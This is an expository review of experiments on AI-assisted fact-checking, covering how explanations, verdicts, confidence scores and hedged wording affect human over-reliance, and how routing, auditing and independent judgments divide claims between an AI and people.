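Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line.

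When the AI explained its answer by drawing a route through the maze, people over-relied on it less in the largest mazes. The route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve themselves without much more effort. To reduce over-reliance, an explanation has to save people a lot of work compared with doing the task alone.

The explanation also has to be easy to check. When the AI listed the same route in words, such as "left, up, right", people relied on wrong suggestions about as often as when they saw no explanation. When the drawn route changed colour after passing through a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, but it shows that an explanation can make errors very hard to miss.

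People also checked more carefully when accuracy paid better, following wrong suggestions less often when they earned 50 cents per correct maze than when they earned 1 cent. The same explanation may therefore work better for a journalist whose name is on the article than for someone paid a flat rate per claim.

Mazes are easier to check than most claims because participants can compare the AI's explanation with the walls on the screen, whereas an error in an explanation of a factual claim may not be visible there. Participants also practised on mazes where they learned the right answer immediately. This feedback, which fact-checkers seldom get, taught participants what the AI's mistakes looked like.

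An explanation written as a paragraph of prose takes work to check because readers have to find each step in the sources themselves. An assistant can make checking easier by linking each factual statement to the sentence that supports it, shown in its original context, and by showing calculations in full. For bus ridership in Harwick, someone could check the explanation in less than a minute if it gave the two annual totals, each linked to the transit authority's report, and the calculation (9.6 − 8.0) ÷ 8.0 = 20 percent.

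Zhu and colleagues found that adding information from outside the explanation reliably helped raters find errors. For mathematics, they compared the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation to show any disagreement. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check. Rewriting explanations in a different style did not reliably help, nor did adding expressions of doubt that matched the model's confidence.

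Some claims take a lot of work to check however good the explanation is. If the verdict is that Harwick has raised fares since 2019, the checker needs to see only the 2023 minutes that record the increase. If the verdict is that fares have not risen, no single document can prove it, because the search may have missed one that records an increase. The explanation should then list every year since 2019 with the price list or minutes that cover it, and leave a visible gap for any year without one.

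## Showing the checker an AI verdict and confidence score

Much of the harm from a wrong explanation comes from the verdict it contains. An assistant can also show its verdict alone or with only a confidence score. To separate the effects of these parts, Jain and colleagues removed different parts of one assistant's output and gave each version to a different group of raters.

### Ten versions of one assistant

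The assistant was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, with extra training on human-written fact-checks. It checked sentences that Google's chatbot had produced for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The table lists the layers of its output, with an example about vitamin C in strawberries.

| Layer | What raters saw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Each query, with links and short extracts | Results for "recommended daily value of vitamin c" |
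| Evidence | A numbered list of word-for-word quotations from the results | A food database gives 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries |
| Reasoning | Each claim in the sentence, with an explanation | Adults need 40 mg a day, so strawberries are a good source |
| Verdicts | A rating for each claim and for the whole sentence | Accurate |
| Confidence | Low, medium or high, with a rounded percentage | High (95%) |

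One group of raters worked unaided, one saw only the search results, and another saw the search results and the evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Each group had about 72 online workers, and nobody belonged to more than one. Assisted raters saw warnings in several places on the screen that the assistant could be wrong.

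Jain and colleagues scored the groups on 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less. The AI's verdict was right on 60.5 percent of them. People did better, so these are the sentences worth sending to a person. In the table, q1 is again people's accuracy where the AI was right, and q0 is their accuracy where it was wrong.

| What raters saw | q1 | q0 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
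| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 47% | about 69% |
| Two opposed arguments | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

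The figures marked "about" are estimates from the overall scores and regression results. One caption in the paper lists unaided accuracy as 69.3 percent, but the statistical appendix lists 67.3 percent, which also fits the separate scores for right and wrong verdicts.

Evidence-only assistance was the only kind that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The lack of harm is a little surprising, because the quotations came from the same model run that produced the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may often have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. Search results alone made no clear difference, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the assistant picking out the useful passages.

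Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was about 45 percent, compared with 61.5 percent without AI help. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also did significant harm.

Showing a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, did not cause a statistically significant loss. But these versions can't be assumed safe, because at least one came very close to the significance threshold, with an estimated loss almost as large as the one from a verdict with a confidence score.

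Compared with showing evidence alone, showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. To break even, the AI would therefore have to be right about 74 percent of the time, which is close to the figures from the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues. The AI was well below that on these sentences, though it was right 87.7 percent of the time on the full set of 1,918. Where its confidence was higher, some other kinds of help seemed to work better than evidence alone.

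Showing raters two opposed arguments neither helped nor harmed. Raters may have ignored the arguments because they had twice as much text to read as in any other version. The model also had not been trained to argue both sides, so a better debate might have helped.

Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues offered some new groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from about 61 to 67 percent. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did far worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. Higher pay did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because following a line through a maze takes only care, while checking a sentence also takes some skill at searching.

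Raters in all nine assisted groups took longer per sentence than unaided raters. Those who saw only search results took the longest.

### How firm these results are

The harm from wrong verdicts is better established than the benefit from evidence. When nine kinds of help are each compared with no help, there is up to a 37 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that at least one will look significant even if none has any effect. The usual simple correction for this requires a p-value below about 0.006. The losses from reasoning with verdicts meet that threshold, with p-values below 0.001, but the overall gain from evidence does not, with a p-value of 0.023.

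Evidence was significantly better than only two of the other eight kinds of help, the opposed arguments and the verdict with a confidence score. In a follow-up, 264 raters given only evidence scored 75.1 percent on the same sentences, but some of them had done the task before. A later repeat with more practised raters found no clear benefit from evidence.

The finding of no harm is also uncertain. The AI was wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences, so although evidence-only raters showed a small gain on those, the true effect could be a small loss.

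The raters came from a general online pool, and professional fact-checkers might resist a wrong verdict better. All the versions came from one assistant, and a current model would make fewer mistakes and probably different ones. The choice of low-confidence sentences also matters, because the AI's reasoning was unusually likely to be wrong on them.

The scoring may also have penalised caution. Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer and treated "unsupported" as meaning inaccurate, although "unproven" is sometimes the best answer a fact-checker can give. A version that rightly left raters undecided would therefore have scored lower than it should have.

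### Verdicts on news headlines

Other experiments show how verdicts affect news readers, who have less time and less reason to check than a paid rater. In an early one, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about 13. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that many of the true stories were too recent for the model to have seen.

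They then asked 2,159 Americans either whether they believed the headlines or whether they would share them. Some had to see ChatGPT's answers, and others saw only the headlines. The answers did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, though two headlines are very few to generalise from. Willingness to share the three true headlines that ChatGPT got right rose by 11 points.

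Human fact-checks did much better, widening the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points. But these checks were always right and began by saying plainly whether the claim was true or false, while ChatGPT gave the right verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the data on human fact-checks a year later. So the comparison can't show that readers prefer a human source.

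A third group could choose whether to open ChatGPT's answers. People who opened an answer that correctly called a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left it closed. The answers probably didn't cause this, since people chose which ones to open. Some may have opened an answer to confirm a headline they already believed, then ignored it.

Chatbots with web search now get far more headlines right. In two studies reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the right verdict on 80 to 91 percent of headlines, depending on the study, the chatbot and whether the headline was true.

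The 705 participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust again. Every reply began with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", followed by a short explanation with sources. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
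| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict lowered people's trust in it about as much as a right verdict raised it. People resisted wrong verdicts somewhat better when the headline was false. Nobody rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from thinking about them again. But trust moved in opposite directions after "True" and "False", so the chatbot's replies probably caused most of the change.

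He and colleagues set up half of their chatbots to use left-leaning sources and half to use right-leaning ones. This made surprisingly little difference, even when the sources leaned the opposite way from the reader. They also required the chatbots to consult professional fact-checks where possible, and they warn that a general chatbot may be wrong more often. This matters for a newsroom, which mostly needs help with claims nobody has checked yet.

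### What a confidence score does to a reader

Confidence scores are meant to help people judge when to doubt an AI verdict, but people respond to them even when they are uninformative. The experiment in *Show me the evidence* paired high and low certainty equally often with right and wrong verdicts, so the score could not help people judge whether the AI was right. People used the AI's verdict 63 percent of the time when its certainty was high and 47 percent when it was low. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, they were also slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high.

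In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found a similar but much smaller effect in an experiment with 5,151 Americans. Each person saw one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Half the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which again was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

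On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 on average and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. The same people gave right and wrong answers those same two averages, so the displayed confidence affected their ratings as much as correctness did. The effect was about the same whether confidence was shown as a label, a percentage or in words.

Low confidence scores can make people more careful. In an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that low scores made people trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer to make a diagnosis. This is useful if the low scores fall on the AI's mistakes, but otherwise people spend extra time doubting good advice.

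Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not improve decisions. Suppose an AI is right on 95 percent of claims when its score is high and 60 percent when it is low. If checkers working alone would get 90 percent of the high-score claims and 55 percent of the low-score claims right, they should follow the AI on both, so the score doesn't change what they should do. If they would instead get 70 percent of the low-score claims right, they would do 10 percentage points better on those claims by relying on their own judgment than by following the AI.

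*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that showed the first of these problems. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence advice, but their decisions didn't improve because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI.

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, adding the confidence score to the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy on the AI's mistakes by only about 2 points, which may be chance. Raters could have gained by ignoring the verdict whenever the score was low, because the score was fairly well calibrated and people were better than the AI on the low-confidence sentences.

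### What readers think the number means

One reason may be that people don't know how to read the number. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was right or how closely the answer matched its source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

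The way researchers calculate the score can add to the confusion. The assistant in *Show me the evidence* judged a claim about windmills "False" with 31 percent certainty. That number came from a measure of how evenly the model's probabilities were spread between true and false. But a reader could reasonably take it to mean a 31 percent chance that the claim was false, and therefore a 69 percent chance that it was true, which would contradict the verdict.

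The assistant built by Jain and colleagues had a different scale. It chose whichever of two verdicts was more common among its usable attempts, and its score was the percentage of those attempts that reached that verdict, so the score could not fall below 50 percent. A score of 60 percent meant that 40 percent of the attempts had reached the opposite verdict. Someone who assumes the scale starts at zero may find 60 percent fairly reassuring.

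A track record would be easier to understand than a confidence score. An assistant could display "Of the last 200 verdicts with a score like this, 122 were right." The newsroom would have to keep that count on its own claims and restart it when it changes the model.

An overconfident score can also damage trust later. When Warren and colleagues told people whether the chatbot's answer was right, those who had seen a wrong answer with high confidence lost more trust than those who had seen a wrong answer with low confidence. After this, a checker may start ignoring the assistant even when it is right.

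### Putting doubt into words

Phrases such as "I'm not sure" avoid false precision, but small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84 percent with "I'm pretty confident it's".

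Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making them more accurate. If a phrase makes people doubt right and wrong answers equally, they will rely less on wrong answers but also too little on right ones.

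The headline experiments show that the wording of an inconclusive verdict can matter. When ChatGPT was unsure in 2023, its answers often began with "It is possible that", and belief in those false headlines rose. In both studies by He and colleagues, trust in false headlines fell when the chatbot's verdict was "Unverifiable". The ChatGPT experiment differed from these studies in many other ways, but a reader could easily take "possible" as mild support and "unverifiable" as a warning, without learning from either word what is missing.

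More detail about the AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, along with a small OpenAI model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on the words the model was least sure of.

None of these ways of showing uncertainty improved accuracy, which was 66 percent without uncertainty information and 62 to 65 percent with it. The shaded words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. The scores tended to be overconfident, as is common with such models, so better-calibrated scores might have helped more.

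An AI's doubt is probably most useful to a checker when it points to something they can look up. For the mayor's claim about bus fares, "I found no price list for 2023" directs the checker to the year the fare went up, while "62 percent confident" gives them nothing to look up. The note about the price list is useful even if the AI is generally bad at estimating its own accuracy, because the checker can look for the list themselves.

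### Why an early verdict can end the search

A checker who sees "true, 90 percent" at the top of the screen can finish by agreeing with the AI, instead of having to keep looking until the evidence settles the claim. They now ask whether they have a good reason to overrule the AI rather than what the evidence shows, and they won't have a reason if they haven't opened the sources, such as council minutes.

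He and colleagues connect this to a psychological theory that people rely on simple cues unless they need more certainty and the extra effort seems worthwhile. They cite research in which readers usually treated a fact-checker's warning label as such a cue and did not look further. A chatbot makes it easier to ask for an explanation and sources, but these may be wrong in the same way as its verdict.

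Extra information about the AI's confidence can have a similar effect. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a score for each step of the reasoning searched the web less and opened links for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for people who saw no scores. One participant said they hadn't checked because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

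A verdict doesn't always stop people from looking at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, most people who saw only a verdict and a confidence percentage still opened all the evidence, which was one click away. A bare verdict may also leave people curious about the reasons, while an explanation makes them feel that someone has already checked.

The obvious remedy is to hide the verdict until the checker has read the evidence and recorded an answer, but people may then stick to that answer even when the AI is right. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people were right 37 percent of the time when they answered first and 50 percent of the time after seeing the AI's answer, although the researchers had told them that the AI's usual accuracy was about 76 percent. Seeing an explanation after that made them more confident but no more accurate.

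*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same reluctance across ten datasets, including medical images, online reviews and news headlines. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. They were therefore somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad, but missed most of the corrections they needed. Berger and colleagues got more accurate results by keeping the first person's answer and the AI's separate and asking a second person to settle disagreements.

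When the AI and the person disagreed in these datasets, the AI was right about three times in five, so neither answer should be accepted automatically. If a checker in Harwick has marked the fare claim true and the assistant then shows "false", the sensible next step is to reopen the price lists and minutes to see which verdict they support.

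## Dividing cases between AI and people

Fact-checkers who see an AI's verdict often misjudge whether to believe it. Routing spares them that decision on most claims by using the AI's answer for some claims and a person's answer for the rest, usually based on the AI's confidence.

### How confidence routing works

Jain and colleagues used their AI's confidence score to decide which sentences people would rate. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, and about 33 runs on average gave a usable answer. The score was the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict. If it was above a threshold, they accepted that verdict. Otherwise, people rated the sentence, and the majority label became the answer.

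Suppose the AI checks the Harwick mayor's sentence about ridership and fares and gives 33 usable answers, 19 "inaccurate" and 14 "accurate". Its verdict is "inaccurate" with a confidence of 58 percent. If the threshold is 62 percent, the sentence goes to people.

A score from only 33 runs is approximate. If the model would reach the same verdict 70 percent of the time in the long run, about one such batch in six would still score below 62 percent.

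Routing changes overall accuracy by

share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

People can therefore be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve the result, as long as they beat it on the sentences they receive.

### The arithmetic on 1,918 sentences

The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the 1,918 sentences. With a threshold of 62 percent, 280 of them went to people. These counts are approximate and based on the published percentages.

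| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 | 125 |
| 62% or less | 280 | 169 | 111 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 | 236 |

The AI was right on 60.5 percent of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3 percent, or about 200. Adding the 1,513 right answers above the threshold gives 1,713, or 89.3 percent of all the sentences. The formula gives the same result, since 14.6 percent of the sentences times an advantage of 10.8 points is a gain of 1.6 points.

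Raters with evidence-only assistance did better. Their majority was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 cases, or about 237, which brings the total correct to 1,750, or 91.2 percent. Jain and colleagues report 91.3 percent, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

Much of this gain depends on having several raters. A single rater with the same evidence was right 75.1 percent of the time, which would give an overall accuracy of 89.8 percent. A newsroom with one checker per claim is likely to get closer to that figure.

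### How far to trust the gain

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold by trying many on the same 1,918 sentences they used to score the result. This tends to exaggerate the gain, because the best threshold in a sample is best partly because people happened to do well there. The gain with unaided raters is a net 30 sentences, so a little luck could change it noticeably. The significance test (p = 0.012) treats the threshold as if they had fixed it in advance.

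However, a range of thresholds below 74 percent beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on a threshold of exactly 62 percent. In a later round with new ratings, the same threshold gave 90.3 percent with unaided raters. But that round reused the sentences and the AI's scores, so it didn't test the threshold on new sentences.

The further gain from evidence, from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, is less certain. Some of it may come from practice, because the unaided ratings came from the first round, while the evidence round came later and was open to people who had already done the task. When the later round compared both conditions among practised raters, routing reached 90.3 percent without help and 90.5 percent with evidence. Either practice produced much of the earlier gain, or evidence mostly helps people who are still learning the task.

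The unaided baseline is also uncertain. The paper gives two figures for the accuracy of the first round's majority labels on all 1,918 sentences, 80.6 percent and 84.7 percent. If the higher figure is right, evidence may have improved accuracy less than it seems.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a cleaner test by setting their cut-offs with one group of people and testing them on another. Participants judged statements based on Wikipedia and could search the web. GPT-4o, without web access, gave each statement a probability of being true. Agarwal and colleagues calculated from 1,501 people's answers that, if people saw this probability, they should judge the statements GPT-4o rated between 33 and 69 percent, and the AI should decide the rest. They then tried several arrangements on 2,000 new participants.

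| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Routing, with the probability hidden from people | 74.7% |
| Routing, with the probability shown to people | 74.9% |

Routing beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, even though the AI was more accurate than people overall. This is good evidence that a gain can hold with new people, but the gain is small for a system that sends nearly half of the statements to a person.

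Dividing cases between AI and people improves accuracy less when the AI is stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, a leading model in mid-2026, was right on 86.4 percent of a sample of the same statements. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best routing would still send 14 percent of statements to people, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over full automation.

People would judge about one statement in seven, mostly ones on which they are barely better than the AI. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old model's. Label errors add to the uncertainty. Of 20 statements the new model appeared to get wrong, 12 turned out to have wrong or ambiguous labels.

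### Choosing a threshold

The most accurate threshold isn't always the best one, because reviews take time and some errors do more harm than others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simple rule. Let q be the probability that the AI is right, r the probability that an answer is still wrong after review, c the cost of a review and L the cost of an error. Accepting the AI's answer has an expected cost of (1 − q)·L, and reviewing it costs c + r·L. Review is cheaper if

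q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose an error takes the Harwick newsroom 100 minutes to correct, a review takes 6 minutes, and 20 percent of reviewed answers are still wrong. The newsroom should review claims that the AI has less than a 74 percent chance of getting right. If correcting an error takes ten times as long, the threshold rises to about 79 percent. It never exceeds 80 percent, because above that point the AI is more reliable than the reviewer.

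This rule needs a confidence score that matches the AI's real accuracy. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, avoid that requirement by using a pilot to set the threshold. In their system, one model answers a question and another scores the answer. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, and after a set number of failed attempts the question goes to a person. During the pilot, experts judge the answers that pass. For each possible threshold, Cho and Sun calculate how likely the pilot would be to show so few errors among those answers if the true error rate were at the organisation's limit. They approve the threshold only if this is very unlikely.

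With an error limit of 5 percent, for example, 59 passing answers without an error are enough to approve a single threshold at 95 percent confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A team that tests ten thresholds needs stronger evidence for each, since one might be approved by luck. With the simplest correction, each threshold would need 104 passing answers without an error.

On questions about financial reports, the share of answers this method released without review rose from 2.5 to 24.2 percent as expert judgments accumulated. About 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released answers with consistently high scores, either exceeded the 5 percent limit or released almost no answers. Cho and Sun also prove that a team can't make a system safe just by raising the threshold, because that doesn't always mean fewer errors among the released answers. Their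 guarantee holds only while the models and the kinds of question stay the same.

### Why routing changes which help is best

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on about 92 percent of the sentences above the threshold and 60.5 percent of those below it, so people received the sentences on which the AI's reasoning was least reliable.

Showing raters only the evidence works better than showing them the fuller output, which adds reasoning and verdicts, when the AI's accuracy is below about 74 percent. Its accuracy is below that level on the sentences routed to people, but above it on the full set. If raters responded the same way on every sentence, evidence alone would give 73 percent accuracy on the routed sentences, compared with 70 percent for the fuller output. On all 1,918 sentences, the fuller output would give 81 percent, compared with 77 percent for evidence alone.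 A team that tested its assistant on all its claims could therefore choose the version that works worse on the claims people see.

In the later round with practised raters, routing was right on 90.3 percent of all sentences when the raters worked unaided. Showing them the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered that to 88.9 percent.

Jain and colleagues also tried varying the kind of assistance from sentence to sentence, according to the AI's confidence. This did not improve on using one kind throughout, probably because the AI alone still outperformed assisted raters on the sentences where the fuller output worked best.

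The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Once routing was in place, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The router had already removed the statements with more informative probabilities, leaving people with those near 50 percent, which give a checker almost no information.

### Errors the AI makes with confidence

About 125 of the AI's 236 errors, or about 53 percent, were on sentences above the threshold, so no person saw them. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), earlier research had shown that AI models make consistent errors but had not measured what share of all errors falls among the accepted answers.

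Better raters can't reduce that number. Even if they had been right on all 280 sentences, overall accuracy would have been 93.5 percent. When the majority verdict of the evidence-assisted raters was used, about three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that nobody had looked at. A higher threshold would send people more of these errors, but also many more sentences that the AI gets right, and people would overturn some of those correct verdicts.

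Agreement between runs measures how consistently a model reaches an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. If every search about Harwick's fares returns the press release about "frozen fares", nearly every run may label the claim true, and the router would then accept a false answer with 95 percent confidence.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement between a model's attempts was only weakly related to whether the majority answer was right. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations tested but never above 0.6. On very hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 percent of the time even when at least 80 percent of its attempts agreed. The fact-checking AI was wrong far less often above its threshold, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the task.

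*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with fifteen attempts per question. A detector that measured how much the answers differed in meaning was good at spotting errors that varied between attempts, but did slightly worse than guessing when all the attempts gave the same wrong answer. The paper itself finds that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more consistent. A team that switches to a reasoning model may therefore have fewer errors overall but a larger share of them above the threshold.

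### Auditing the accepted answers

A team can estimate how many of the AI's confident errors get through by checking a random sample of the accepted answers. The team should mix the sample into the ordinary queue and hide the AI's verdicts, which could sway the auditors.

Suppose a team audits 200 of the 1,638 accepted sentences and finds 15 errors. That is 7.5 percent, which suggests about 123 errors in all. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 4.6 to 12 percent, or 75 to 197 errors. The estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish a system with a hundred hidden errors from one with ten.

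As in the search for missed claims, false alarms can inflate the estimate. If 7.6 percent of the answers are wrong, and auditors catch 70 percent of the wrong ones but also reject 10 percent of the right ones, they will reject 14.6 percent of the sample. The estimate would be almost double the truth. If the team knows both rates from test cases with reliable answers, it can correct for them:

true error rate = (share rejected − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

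Here that is (14.6 − 10) ÷ (70 − 10), or about 7.6 percent. A safer approach is to have a skilled checker check the primary sources for every answer the auditors reject and some of those they accept.

A newsroom might also audit a random half of the accepted verdicts on health claims and a random tenth of the others. To estimate the total number of errors, it would count each error found among the health claims as two and each error found among the others as ten.

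Auditing a tenth of the accepted sentences would uncover only about 12 of the 125 errors, even if the auditors made no mistakes. Audits of this size are therefore useful mainly for measuring the error rate and deciding whether to move the threshold, repair the search or stop accepting the AI's answers on some topic.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to decide case by case which of an AI's decisions to audit, as the AI and its errors change over time. The method is meant to limit the share of the AI's errors that escape review while auditing as few decisions as possible. This is difficult because a team learns whether the AI was wrong only when it audits. If Harwick's council moves its minutes to a new website and the assistant's search stops finding them, a newsroom that never audits confident answers may not notice for months.

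### Collecting judgments independently

In another approach, a person judges every case without seeing the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues call their version the hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice*. One person and the AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their shared answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues tested this on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The cases included skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, online reviews, predictions of rearrest and the political headlines from the ChatGPT experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. For each case, Berger's team took every pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out the answer the method would have produced. They compared these answers with those of people who had seen the AI's advice.

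Independent judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5. The gain for the headlines was 3 points, but with only 40 headlines, the plausible range was from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 10.

The gain came from how each method settled disagreements between the AI and the first person. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

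| Who settled the disagreement | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without the advice | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer. In six of the ten datasets, they had already judged the same cases without AI, which may have made them less willing to change their answers than a checker who sees the AI's verdict first.

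Over all cases, independent judgments did about 10 points better than advice when the AI was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, independent judgments are more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time, and in these datasets it was right 77 percent of the time. But a newsroom that cares most about catching the AI's errors might reasonably prefer advice, if its checkers resist bad advice as well as these people did.

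The method also depends on how good people are without help. If each person is right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, its accuracy is

h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the combined accuracy is 82.6 percent, better than either alone. If people are right only 55 percent of the time, it falls to about 70 percent, well below the AI alone.

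Advice did better in one such case, spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's verdict and its accuracy rate beat the independent method by 6 points. Berger and colleagues also compared the method with 16 forms of advice that came with explanations or similar information. It did better than 11 of them, about as well as two and worse than three, all three from the hotel reviews. A checker facing a fine point of virology may likewise have no useful judgment to contribute.

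The second person matters most because they decide every disputed case. The method worked better than advice when that person's performance was average or strong, but worse when it was weak. A newsroom could therefore have junior checkers give the first answers and keep its most experienced checker for disagreements. Between 20 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset.

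An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), compared the method with a majority vote among people. Cut-offs for the AI's answers that were set on separate data gave results that closely matched those from cut-offs fitted to the test data, so the method's advantage is less likely to come from a lucky choice of cut-off.

Applied to the 1,918 sentences, the formula gives 89.2 percent with single unaided raters, almost the same as routing with a majority of unaided raters. The real figure would probably be lower, because people and AI tend to find the same sentences hard. This method would also take about 2,500 ratings, compared with about 1,500 for routing. But a person would look at every sentence, including the 125 on which the AI was confidently wrong. If each rater is right on 60 percent of those, the first would dispute the AI's answer and the second would overrule it on 36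 percent of them, or about 45 sentences, while routing would correct none.

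## How experience and practice change the effect

People get better at fact-checking with practice, and AI help that raises a beginner's accuracy can leave an experienced checker's accuracy unchanged or even lower it.

When Jain and colleagues first had people rate their 1,918 sentences, the average unaided rater was right 75.1 percent of the time. For a final round of experiments, they returned to the same pool of online workers, which by then included people who had done the task before or had checked facts for other teams. Unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7 percent.

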